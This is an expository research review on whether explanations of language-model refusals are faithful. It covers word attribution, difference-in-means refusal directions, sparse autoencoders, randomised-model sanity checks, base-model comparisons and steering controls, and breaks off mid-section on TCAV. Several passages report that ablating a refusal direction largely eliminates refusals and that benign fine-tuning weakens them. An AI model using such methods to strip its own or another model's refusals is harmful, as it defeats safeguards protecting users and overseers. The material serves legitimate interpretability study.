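# Testing whether concept-level explanations of refusals and harmful outputs are faithful

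## What is being explained, and what it means for an explanation to be faithful

Refusal is when a language model declines to do what a user asks, usually because its developers trained it to turn down requests that could lead to harm. Researchers want to know why a model refuses some requests and answers others, and why it sometimes produces harmful text or refuses a harmless request (over-refusal). Their explanations fall into two main families. Attribution methods score the words of the request, or the components of the model, by how much each contributed to the output. Concept methods identify a direction or feature inside the model and give it a name such as "harmfulness" or "refusal".

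The worry that explanations may be unfaithful is older than language models. A saliency map, which is meant to mark the pixels that mattered to an image classifier, can look sensible and still have little to do with what the classifier computed. Researchers developed tests to catch such maps. Before applying similar tests to refusal, we need to be clear about what the model computes when it refuses and what it would mean for an explanation to match that computation.

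### From a prompt to a response

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives two requests that differ in one word: "List the steps required to build a bomb" and "List the steps required to build a cake". A typical chat model refuses the bomb request with a reply that begins "I am sorry but", and answers the cake request with "Here are the steps".

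The model first cuts the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer adds two things to each vector: the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small feed-forward network, which works on each vector separately. If $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ on entering layer $l$, then

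$$h_i^{(l+1)} = h_i^{(l)} + \text{attention}_i^{(l)} + \text{feed-forward}_i^{(l)}.$$

These running vectors are the model's activations. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, has 28 layers and 3,072 numbers in each vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. It therefore generates a refusal one token at a time, like any other response.

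A vector of 3,072 numbers is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and an activation direction is an arrow in that space. If $\hat r$ is an arrow of length one, the dot product $\hat r \cdot h$ measures how far the activation $h$ lies along it. Many researchers suppose that models represent concepts as directions, so that activations for dangerous requests lie further along some arrow than those for harmless ones. This is a hypothesis, but it has worked well in practice, and methods that explain a refusal by a direction depend on it.

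### Three ways to explain one refusal

Word scores explain a number, $f$, that is high when the model is about to refuse. Choosing this number is a large part of the difficulty. The simplest score for word $i$ is the gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which $f$ changes when that word's vector $x_i$ changes slightly. The gradient takes little compute, but it describes only tiny changes. Where $f$ has already levelled off near its maximum, the word that pushed it there can get a score close to zero.

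Integrated gradients repair this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline $x'$, a row of blanks for instance, to the real request $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt.$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the whole change in $f$ between the baseline and the request. However, most points on the path are blends of word vectors that correspond to no text. These points are off-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the model receives in normal use, so its behaviour there may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real requests.

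Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the players are the words. For each subset $S$ of the other words one compares $f$ with and without word $i$, and then takes a weighted average:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ words. Some invented numbers show how it works. Let only "build" and "bomb" vary, and suppose the model refuses with probability 0.02 when both are blank, 0.04 with "build" alone, 0.60 with "bomb" alone and 0.90 with both. Adding "bomb" raises the probability by 0.58 if it comes first and by 0.86 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.72. "Build" gets the average of 0.02 and 0.30, which is 0.16. Together they account for the full rise of 0.88. Deleting one word at a time from the complete request would instead give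 0.86 and 0.30, which add up to more than there is to explain, because the two words do part of their work in combination. An eight-word request already has 256 subsets, so in practice software such as the SHAP package estimates the values from a sample.

On real prompts, these scores tend to be highest for the words a reader would expect. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) applied gradient-based scores to harmless prompts that provoke refusals, and the highest-scoring words were ones people associate with harmful activities. In a request for a "dangerous cake" that could "explode with flavor", the words "dangerous" and "explode" scored well above the average.

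A concept direction explains the refusal from the inside. The usual recipe is a difference in means. One runs the model on a set $D_{\text{harm}}$ of harmful requests and a set $D_{\text{safe}}$ of harmless ones, records the activation at a chosen layer $l$ and token position $i$, and subtracts the averages:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harm}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harm}}} h_i^{(l)}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{safe}}|}\sum_{q \in D_{\text{safe}}} h_i^{(l)}(q).$$

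If the two sets held only the bomb and cake requests, $r$ would contain everything that separates bombs from cakes, including sugar. Averaging over many requests is meant to cancel out the topics and leave what harmful requests have in common. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one such direction in each of 13 open chat models. Removing it sharply reduced refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, so they called it both necessary and sufficient for refusal. However, nearly all the harmful requests are also refused, and they usually come from different collections of prompts than the harmless ones. The name researchers give $r$ is therefore an interpretation, because the subtraction alone cannot show whether $r$ represents harmfulness, refusal or the source of the prompts.

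A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, breaks the activation into many parts. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad h \approx b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_f a_f\, d_f.$$

Each entry $f$ is a feature, with a fixed direction $d_f$ and a strength $a_f$; the ReLU function sets negative strengths to zero. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, trained an SAE with 12,288 features on Llama-3.2-3B. On a given token, 40 of these features are active. A person, or often another language model, then reads the prompts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it. For the bomb request, the explanation might list a feature for weapons, active at the word "bomb", and a feature for apologetic openings, active at the end of the request.

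Both the labels and the sum can mislead. One feature in Habibi and colleagues' dictionary was active on requests for conspiracy stories and on requests to extract subject lines from corporate emails, and no short label covers both. The sum is also only approximate. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) used an SAE whose features reproduced about half of the variance in the activations of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, so the explanation left out the other half.

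Researchers test these explanations by changing the input or the model's internals and observing the output. Ablation removes a word, a model component or a direction. Ablating a direction means setting the activation's projection onto it to zero. Steering adds a vector to an activation while the model runs, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ controls the strength. Activation patching copies an internal state from one run into another. If copying a state from the cake run into the bomb run shifts the opening from "I" towards "Here", that state contained information that affected the refusal.

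### Looking right and being right

An explanation is plausible to the degree that it looks right to people, and faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes. The distinction comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts their view that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation can have either property without the other. Anyone can guess, without examining the model, that "bomb" is the reason it refuses to help build a bomb, and this guess is highly plausible but may or may not describe the computation. An explanation could also track the activations perfectly in a code that no human can read.

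Plausibility is easily mistaken for faithfulness. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) computed word scores for refusals by Llama-3.1-8B and compared them with trigger words marked in each prompt beforehand. SHAP matched the marked words with an accuracy of 0.82, integrated gradients with 0.76 and single-word deletion with 0.71. The marked words are those the benchmark's makers expected to cause a refusal, and they cannot show which words did so in this model. The paper nevertheless treats the scores as accuracy in finding the words that induce refusal. On that reading, it is a little odd that single-word deletion scored lowest, because it is the only one of the three methods that simply removes one word and observes the effect.

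Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so measures of faithfulness are proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that different proxies rest on different assumptions, may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and can give results that vary with the task and the model.

The proxies used in work on refusal mostly measure four properties of the component that an explanation names, such as a direction. The component is sufficient if changing it is enough to produce the behaviour, as when adding the direction while the model reads the cake request makes it refuse to give a recipe. It is necessary if the behaviour does not occur without it, as when removing the direction stops the model from refusing the bomb request. It is specific if comparable changes elsewhere do not have the same effect and changing it does not affect unrelated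 behaviour. It is unique if no other component would work equally well.

None of these implies the others. Habibi and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction at each layer of Llama-3.2-3B and tested the most promising ones on 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests. At one layer, adding the direction made the model refuse 13 of the harmless requests, but the model still refused 9 of the harmful ones after the direction was removed. That direction was largely sufficient for refusal but not necessary. At the next layer, removing the direction eliminated all but one refusal, but adding it caused none. A direction at a slightly later layer passed both tests, with no refusals after removal and 15 of the 16 harmless requests refused after addition. The sample is small, but the layer where the direction was sufficient without being necessary was also the one where harmful and harmless requests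 were easiest to tell apart. A direction can therefore separate two kinds of request very cleanly without being what the model relies on.

Necessity is the hardest of the four to test, because models can be redundant. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) found SAE features for refusal that become active again when certain earlier features are removed. In such a model, removing the feature that caused the output in the normal run could leave the output unchanged, because another feature takes over. A naive test would then reject a correct explanation that names the removed feature. Redundancy also makes uniqueness rare. Kazei found three directions that are far from parallel to one another but have much the same effect on refusal.

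### What refusal papers call "faithful"

Papers on refusal seldom mean all four properties when they call something faithful, and they do not agree on which ones they do mean.

For Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, faithfulness is the share of an effect that part of the network recovers. They steer a model towards or away from refusal, let the steering act only through a chosen subnetwork $C$, hold everything else at its unsteered values, and compute

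$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

Here $M$ is the whole network, $\emptyset$ is the unsteered model, and $m$ is the difference in score between the steered model's top next token and the unsteered model's. A value of 1 means full recovery, and the threshold for calling a subnetwork faithful is 0.85. In the three models studied, about a tenth of the connections was enough to reach it. However, this test only measures how well the subnetwork recovers the effect of steering. The subnetwork may carry an added vector to the output very well even if an ordinary refusal of the bomb request takes a different route.

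*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) audits methods for ranking the rows of a model's weight matrices. It uses "faithfulness" to mean sufficiency plus specificity, and expressly makes no claim of necessity or uniqueness. That standard is reasonable for someone who wants to edit a model, but, as the paper points out, interpreting the top-ranked rows as the mechanism behind refusal also requires necessity.

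Yeo and colleagues set a looser condition, under which a set of SAE features is faithful to refusal if turning the features up or down changes how readily the model refuses. A crude enough disturbance might change the refusal rate too, so it matters that they also measured how their changes affected the model's fluency and reasoning.

Other definitions start from what an explanation is for. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness in terms of prediction, so reading a faithful explanation should help someone predict the model's answers to similar questions, regardless of how the model computes them. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) studies models' explanations of their own answers and measures the gap between the concepts an explanation implies were influential and the ones that actually were.

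These differences matter in practice. Suppose that adding a direction makes a model refuse, but ordinary refusals do not need that direction. The direction could satisfy Yeo and colleagues' condition and, with the right controls, a standard like that of Eswar and colleagues. Yet an auditor would learn very little from it about why the model refused the bomb request.

### Why a refusal is harder to explain than a label

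An image classifier outputs a score for each label, and a saliency map explains one of those scores, such as the score for "cat". A refusal is a property of a whole response and has no such score. It can also be partial. Yuan and colleagues, for example, count an answer as a partial refusal if the model first declines and then supplies the information anyway. When Habibi and colleagues labelled responses to 11,000 prompts, they needed four types of refusal (direct, redirecting, selective and correcting) and five types of compliance.

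Newer training methods make refusal even harder to distinguish from compliance. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose among a direct answer, a "safe completion" that stays general and non-operational, and a refusal that offers alternatives. There is no good yes-or-no answer to whether a model that gives a safe completion has refused.

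Attribution still needs a single number, and studies usually take it from the opening of the response, because the first token tends to differ between harmful and harmless requests. *SDialog* (2025) found that Llama-3 8B gives "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token on harmful requests, while on harmless ones the most likely first token is "Here", at 0.26. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes a common score that adds up the first-position probabilities of a fixed set $R$ of refusal tokens, $\sum_{t \in R} p(t \mid \text{prompt})$. Patching studies often use the difference between the probabilities of two openings, which for the bomb and cake requests is $P(\text{Here}) - P(\text{I})$. Yeo and colleagues, who use this difference, acknowledge that it is a proxy, since no single token identifies a refusal.

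The right opening to score also depends on the model. Of 91 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), 87 began "I'm sorry, but I". Scoring only the opening "I can't" would miss nearly all of them.

The figures most favorable to the proxy come from *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026). In responses to questions about hazardous knowledge, 99.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals began with "I", compared with 1.7% of its other answers. For Qwen3-8B, 94.4% of refusals and 0.8% of other answers began with "I" or "As". However, the paper identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which almost guarantees that refusals contain an "I". Qwen3-8B also refused rarely, giving 375 refusals and almost 29,000 other answers, so by these figures only about 60% of its responses that began with "I" or "As" were refusals.

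Habibi and colleagues provide a stricter check, because they used a language model and human reviewers to label complete responses by their meaning. Their score was the log-probability of "I can't" at the start of the response. The phrase covered about 88% of the refusals in their 11,000 responses. On a balanced sample, the score had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.764. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. At 0.764, nearly one pair in four is ranked in the wrong order. They also report that the score was very low even for prompts the model refused, which is hard to reconcile with the 88% figure unless the phrase often comes after the opening words. Whatever the reason, word scores computed on this log-probability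 would contain considerable noise unrelated to the attribution method.

Kazei's experiment shows that an answer can open like a refusal without being one. The refusals were of a different kind, in which Qwen3-1.7B declines a factual question because it lacks the knowledge, typically with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei took 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and added a vector to its activations once, just before the first word of the answer. Without the vector, 10% of the answers opened with refusal vocabulary and none counted as refusals. With the vector at its strongest, every answer opened that way, but only 30% were refusals when read in full. In the rest, the model began as if to decline and then answered.

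Making the model start with the same words, without changing its activations, led to refusals at about the same rate, one in three. So the direction appears to determine the opening, and ordinary text generation produces the rest. The size of the gap varies. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, a very strong push turned 87% of such answers into full refusals, while gentler pushes turned 30 to 40% into full refusals. Kazei did not test whether this direction coincides with the one for safety refusals, but the experiment shows that an explanation can be completely faithful to the first token and still fail to explain the full response.

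The proxy errs in the opposite direction for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled responses to harmful requests from two reasoning models of the DeepSeek-R1 family. The vast majority began with "Okay" or "Alright", including responses that ended in a refusal. A first-token score would count those refusals as compliance.

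Scoring a whole refusal avoids relying on a single token. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) takes a complete refusal that the model wrote, masks one word of the prompt at a time, and measures how much the refusal's log-likelihood changes while the model's preceding reasoning stays fixed. The score still depends on the refusal's exact wording and on that reasoning. If the reasoning already contains a remark that bombs are dangerous, masking "bomb" in the request may hardly change the score.

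## Randomising the model

A word score should depend on the model, whichever number the score explains. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this requirement for saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed maps for a trained image classifier, replaced its weights with random numbers and computed the maps again. A classifier with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so a map that looks the same for both classifiers cannot show how the trained one recognises a bird. This is a null test, which compares an explanation with one made from something random. The real explanation should be clearly different or better.

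### Saliency maps under random weights

A model with only two weights shows the idea. Let

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2.$$

The gradient explanation is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights give a new explanation. Some methods multiply the gradient by the input, which gives $(w_1x_1, w_2x_2)$. Integrated gradients gives the same result here if the baseline is zero. If the second pixel is black, then $x_2 = 0$ and its score under these methods is zero whatever the weights are, so the map partly reproduces the picture instead of describing the model.

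Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in three ways: all at once, one layer at a time with the others intact, and in a cascade from the output layer down to the input. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network has memorised its training images and does no better than chance on new ones. If its maps match those of a properly trained network, the maps do not depend on the relationship between images and labels.

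Guided backpropagation failed the test because its maps hardly changed, however many layers lost their learned weights. This method computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero as it passes backwards through the network's ReLU units, which gives crisp, attractive maps. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies these maps by a coarser one from the last convolutional layer, also failed. Both methods' maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Plain gradients and ordinary GradCAM passed the test.

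With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network had been randomised, and the sizes of the scores kept much of their ranking. However, the signs of the scores scrambled almost as soon as the top layers changed. This happens because, as in the two-weight model, the input determines where the scores can be large, and the weights determine whether they are positive or negative.

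This failure may not affect word scores. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran the cascade on an image classifier and on BERT, an older language model that they had trained to classify the sentiment of sentences. Integrated gradients again preserved the outline on images, but on text the scores before and after randomisation had a median cosine similarity close to zero. Researchers usually score a word by adding up the scores of all the entries in its vector, and positive and negative terms tend to cancel, which removes the imprint of the input. Integrated gradients for the bomb request would therefore probably pass. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because scores can depend on the weights and still pick out the wrong words.

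Failing is not conclusive either. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the verdict depends on the task. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in the picture. A random network may respond mainly to the digit, and the digit is also the correct answer for the trained network. The two maps can then agree even if the method describes each network correctly. In causal terms the task is a confounder, because it shapes both the trained model and the images on which one compares the maps. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the difference over several tasks $t$ to which an image $x$ could belong:

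$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big]\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x),$$

where $S$ is the saliency map, $M_t$ the model trained on task $t$ and $M'$ the random model. The original test uses only the natural task.

They then built tasks on which a trained and a random network should attend to different things. In one, they deleted the bottom half of about half the digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from cut ones. The guided backpropagation map for a whole digit differed plainly from the random network's map. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both pictures for the random one. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed the test on all these tasks, so it no longer gave a reason to prefer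 one method to the other.

The reply shows that guided backpropagation responds to the model on some tasks. It gives less reason to trust the method in practice, because the evidence is a set of example maps, and on ordinary digits the map still looks much the same with a trained or an untrained network. The confound also matters for refusal. "Bomb" is the most distinctive word in the bomb request and probably also the word that causes the refusal. If a method also scores it highest in a comparison model, the method could be at fault, or both models could actually rely on that word.

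### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same test to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five variants:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a model in which Gaussian noise replaced every weight, with the mean and variance of each original weight matrix preserved;
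- the same kind of random model, but with the trained vectors for the vocabulary left in place;
- Pythia at "step 0", before any training;
- a control, which was the trained model with a fresh random vector substituted for each token every time it occurred, so that no word had a stable identity.

They scored the features with a method called fuzzing. A language model first reads passages that activate a feature and writes an explanation of what the feature responds to. It is then given passages with some tokens marked, and uses the explanation to judge whether those tokens activate the feature. The score is the AUROC of these judgements.

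In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised variants overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The randomised variants scored lower than the trained ones in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as model size increased. A high fuzzing score for a feature in a large model is therefore weak evidence that the feature reflects anything the model learned.

The likely reason is that even a random network receives real text as input. Suppose an input is a sparse combination of features, $x = Dz + \text{noise}$, where only a few entries of $z$ are active at once. A random matrix $W$ turns it into $Wx = (WD)z + \text{noise}$, which combines the same features along new directions. An SAE could then find a feature for the word "bomb" in a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser in toy models,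 but leave open which effect matters more.

One measurement did separate the variants. Let $p_t$ be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, over the passages that activate the feature most. The token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t.$$

A feature that is active only on "bomb" has an entropy of zero, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of $\log 8$, or about 2.1. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features there represent more abstract concepts. In randomised models it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. However, the control had high entropy throughout, because its tokens had no fixed vectors. High entropy therefore suggests an abstract concept only when the feature also has an explanation that predicts where it is active.

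Heap and colleagues leave open that SAEs can capture what trained models learn, and point to earlier work on chess in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. But a good label does not show that a feature reflects a learned computation. A random network could supply the kind of "weapons" feature that is active at "bomb" in an explanation of the bomb refusal. A feature for apologetic openings that is active at the end of the request is less suspect, because the final tokens of a chat prompt are usually the same for every request. Random attention could still carry some information about earlier words to those tokens, so a comparison with a randomised model is worthwhile there too.

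Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. They trained SAEs with either the encoder or the decoder frozen at random values. In a third version, the "soft-frozen" decoder, directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 2B.

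In the main results, the randomised baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Probing tests whether a few features are enough to identify a concept such as sentiment or programming language. Causal editing tests whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, while it still says Parisians speak French.

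Judging such small gaps requires knowing how much the scores vary by chance. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds and found that the smallest trustworthy difference between two single runs was 0.016 for automated interpretability and 0.035 for probing with a single feature. So the 0.03 gap in interpretability is probably real, but the 0.03 gap in probing could be noise. Chanin also found that two other benchmarks, which remove features and measure the effect on a probe, could give an SAE lower scores the longer it trained.

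The headline figures are weaker evidence against SAEs than they look, because at least those for interpretability and causal editing match the soft-frozen version. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers in each activation vector, so two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random start can still reach about 0.6 with almost any other direction, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, which leaves plenty of room for learning. The fully frozen versions did worse on causal editing, scoring 0.57 to 0.63, and only about 30% of the features with a frozen encoder had interpretability scores above 0.7. They also explained about 60% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for a trained SAE. But on probing, a fully frozen decoder matched the trained SAE at one setting, where both scored 0.70. A dictionary of more than 70,000 features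 will contain some that correlate with almost any concept.

Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs. They also tested SAEs on synthetic data with planted features.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some whose activity seemed to predict the emotions shown. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. It treats an explanation as a statistical estimate computed from a finite sample of a model's activity, so the explanation needs a margin of error and an explicit alternative hypothesis. It also argues that "better than guessing" is often the wrong alternative.

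The proposed test is simple. Choose a statistic $T$ that measures how well an explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe. Compute it for the real model, then repeat the whole procedure on $B$ null models, for instance copies with random weights. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)}_{\text{null}} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

With 20 null models, the smallest possible p-value is $1/21$, or about 0.048, so 20 are enough for a test at the usual 5% level.

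The choice of alternative can reverse a conclusion. In the paper, probes trained to read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they did not significantly beat probes trained on 100 random copies of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did so only at the middle layers. The test measures what training added, so layers that fail it may still contain the information, much of which is already present in the words and survives a pass through random layers.

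Geography gave a more favourable result. In Pythia-160M, the vectors for place names predicted latitude and longitude with an $R^2$ of about 0.45 before any layer had processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38, while the last layers of the trained model predicted location clearly better than the random ones. The trained layers therefore added some geographic information to what the place-name vectors already contained.

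Claims about harmfulness directions need this comparison. Harmful and harmless requests usually contain different words, so a probe on a random network would probably separate them well above chance. If that probe reached an AUROC of 0.9 (an invented but plausible figure), a score of 0.95 on the trained model would be much less impressive than it looks against a chance level of 0.5. Only the improvement over the random network could be evidence about safety training.

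### A random model refuses nothing

Randomising the model is a poor test of explanations that rest on behaviour. Suppose $T$ is the drop in the refusal rate when one removes a direction. A language model with random weights produces gibberish, so its refusal rate is zero before and after, and $T_{\text{null}} = 0$ every time. Any direction whose removal lowers the real model's refusal rate at all then gets the best possible p-value, even if removing it merely damages the model.

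Weight randomisation can therefore be applied to word scores, probes and SAE labels, but not to steering or ablation. Word scores need care because their usual target is the probability of an opening such as "I can't". A randomised model still assigns that phrase a probability, so one can compute the scores, but that probability no longer has anything to do with refusing.

One way round this is to randomise the explanation and keep the model, as Korznikov and colleagues do with their frozen SAEs. If features from a frozen SAE changed the refusal rate as much as features from a trained one, the steering result would not support the trained features in particular. Random steering vectors of the same length and directions computed from shuffled sets of prompts work in the same way. *SteerCheck* (2026) describes the random vectors as the standard control.

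Shuffling the training labels could also work in principle. A chat model trained on refusals assigned to requests at random would write fluent text and refuse some requests regardless of harm. This would give behavioural scores a meaningful null value. A direction that controlled refusal equally well in this model and in an ordinary one would probably represent the act of refusing rather than the recognition of harm. The obstacle is that each null model would need its own training run.

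### Base models as a substitute

For many chat models, a base model already exists and is an easier candidate to obtain. It is the same network before developers train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. It writes fluently and represents the concept of a bomb, so it would be an almost ideal null if it never refused.

Arditi and colleagues used base models, which they assumed do not refuse, to investigate where the refusal direction comes from. They took the direction from each chat model and measured how closely the base model's activations aligned with it. The alignment was high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat model. They concluded that safety training repurposes an existing representation. If the direction separates harmful from harmless prompts in a model that does not refuse, then the separation cannot be evidence that the direction represents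 refusal, as its name suggests.

However, base models also refuse harmful requests. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and to their chat versions. On average, the base models refused 48% and the chat models 90%. Both kinds refused only 3% of harmless requests, according to the post's summary, so the base models were not refusing at random. The researchers identified refusals by opening phrases such as "I cannot", so they may have missed some.

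In two of the three, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, removing the refusal direction practically eliminated the base model's refusals. In LLaMA 1 7B, adding a direction could make the base model refuse more, but removing one did not stop its refusals. Many of those refusals were what the post calls "incompetent", meaning the model claimed that it did not understand or could not help.

Contaminated training data is one possible cause. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 came out after ChatGPT's refusals had spread across the web, but LLaMA 1's training data predates ChatGPT. LLaMA 1 still refused about half the harmful requests, so contamination cannot fully explain the refusals. The null value also depends heavily on how the prompt is formatted. In the discussion of the post, a check on Pythia 12B found a refusal rate of 13% with a bare user-and-assistant format and 100% with an introduction describing a helpful,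 polite assistant. A base model predicts how a text will continue, and a text about a polite assistant may well continue with a refusal.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, computed separate refusal directions for the base, intermediate and final chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The base model refused 21% of harmful requests and the final model 98%. The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with the other two. The table shows the results of removing each direction from the final model on harmful requests and adding it on harmless ones.

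| Direction applied to the final chat model | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| Its own | 1% | 100% |
| From the intermediate model | 36% | 98% |
| From the base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model serves as a control here. Its refusal direction, extracted with the same recipe and prompts, has almost no effect on the final model, so the recipe alone cannot explain the strong effect of the final model's own direction. In contrast, truthfulness directions from the base model changed the chat models' true-or-false answers about as well as the chat models' own directions did. Post-training seems to have changed refusal in a way it did not change truthfulness.

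However, adding the base direction to the intermediate model made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, so directions do not always fail to transfer. Du and colleagues chose the most effective layer and token position for each direction, and directions from different layers may differ for reasons unrelated to safety training.

The results of Arditi and colleagues and of Du and colleagues are compatible, although they appear to conflict. The chat model's direction can separate prompts in the base model even if a direction computed from the base model is different, because many directions can separate the same two sets of prompts. Kissane and colleagues likewise found that chat directions work in base models, but this does not guarantee that base directions work in chat models.

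Newer base models are even less suitable as a null, because some developers now include safety training in pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) converted harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why, and added them to the pretraining data. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) found that its pretraining methods reduced the success rate of attacks on base models from 9.9% to 2.9% or 1.0%. Using a base model as a comparison therefore requires knowing how it was trained, which is not public for most commercial models.

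Comparing the chat model with its base model, even a clean one, is a narrower test than comparing it with a random model. It shows what later training changed rather than what the chat model computes. If Gemma 2's chat training mainly strengthened an existing mechanism, a correct explanation of the chat model's refusals would also fit the base model. Rejecting the explanation for that reason would repeat the mistake that Yona and Greenfeld found in the saliency tests.

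One can also compare a chat model with later versions that refuse less. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 models fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Probes that had separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in the original models could still detect harmfulness in the fine-tuned models' activations without retraining, even as refusal weakened. The explanation "the model recognised the request as harmful" could therefore be accurate both for a request the model refuses and for one it answers. Recognising harm may be a real step towards refusal, but the change in those 84 models probably occurred in a later step.

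## Comparing a concept direction with random and relabelled directions

The null test suited to steering keeps the trained model and replaces the direction, because a model with random weights refuses nothing. If adding a "harmfulness" vector makes the model refuse the cake request, researchers can add many other vectors in the same way and count how often they have as large an effect. Choosing these vectors is hard because the test is too easy to pass if they have too little in common with the real one, but even a correct explanation can fail if they resemble it too closely.

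### Random concepts in TCAV

This kind of test is older than the steering of language models. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) for image classifiers. To find out whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, one collects pictures of striped things and a batch of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate their activations at some layer, and the vector $v$ perpendicular to its boundary becomes the concept direction for "striped". For each zebra picture $x$ with activation $f(x)$, the sensitivity is the slope of the zebra score $h$ along $v$:

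$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v.$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which $S(x) > 0$. A TCAV score of 0.9 means a small step in the "striped" direction raises the zebra score for 90% of the pictures.

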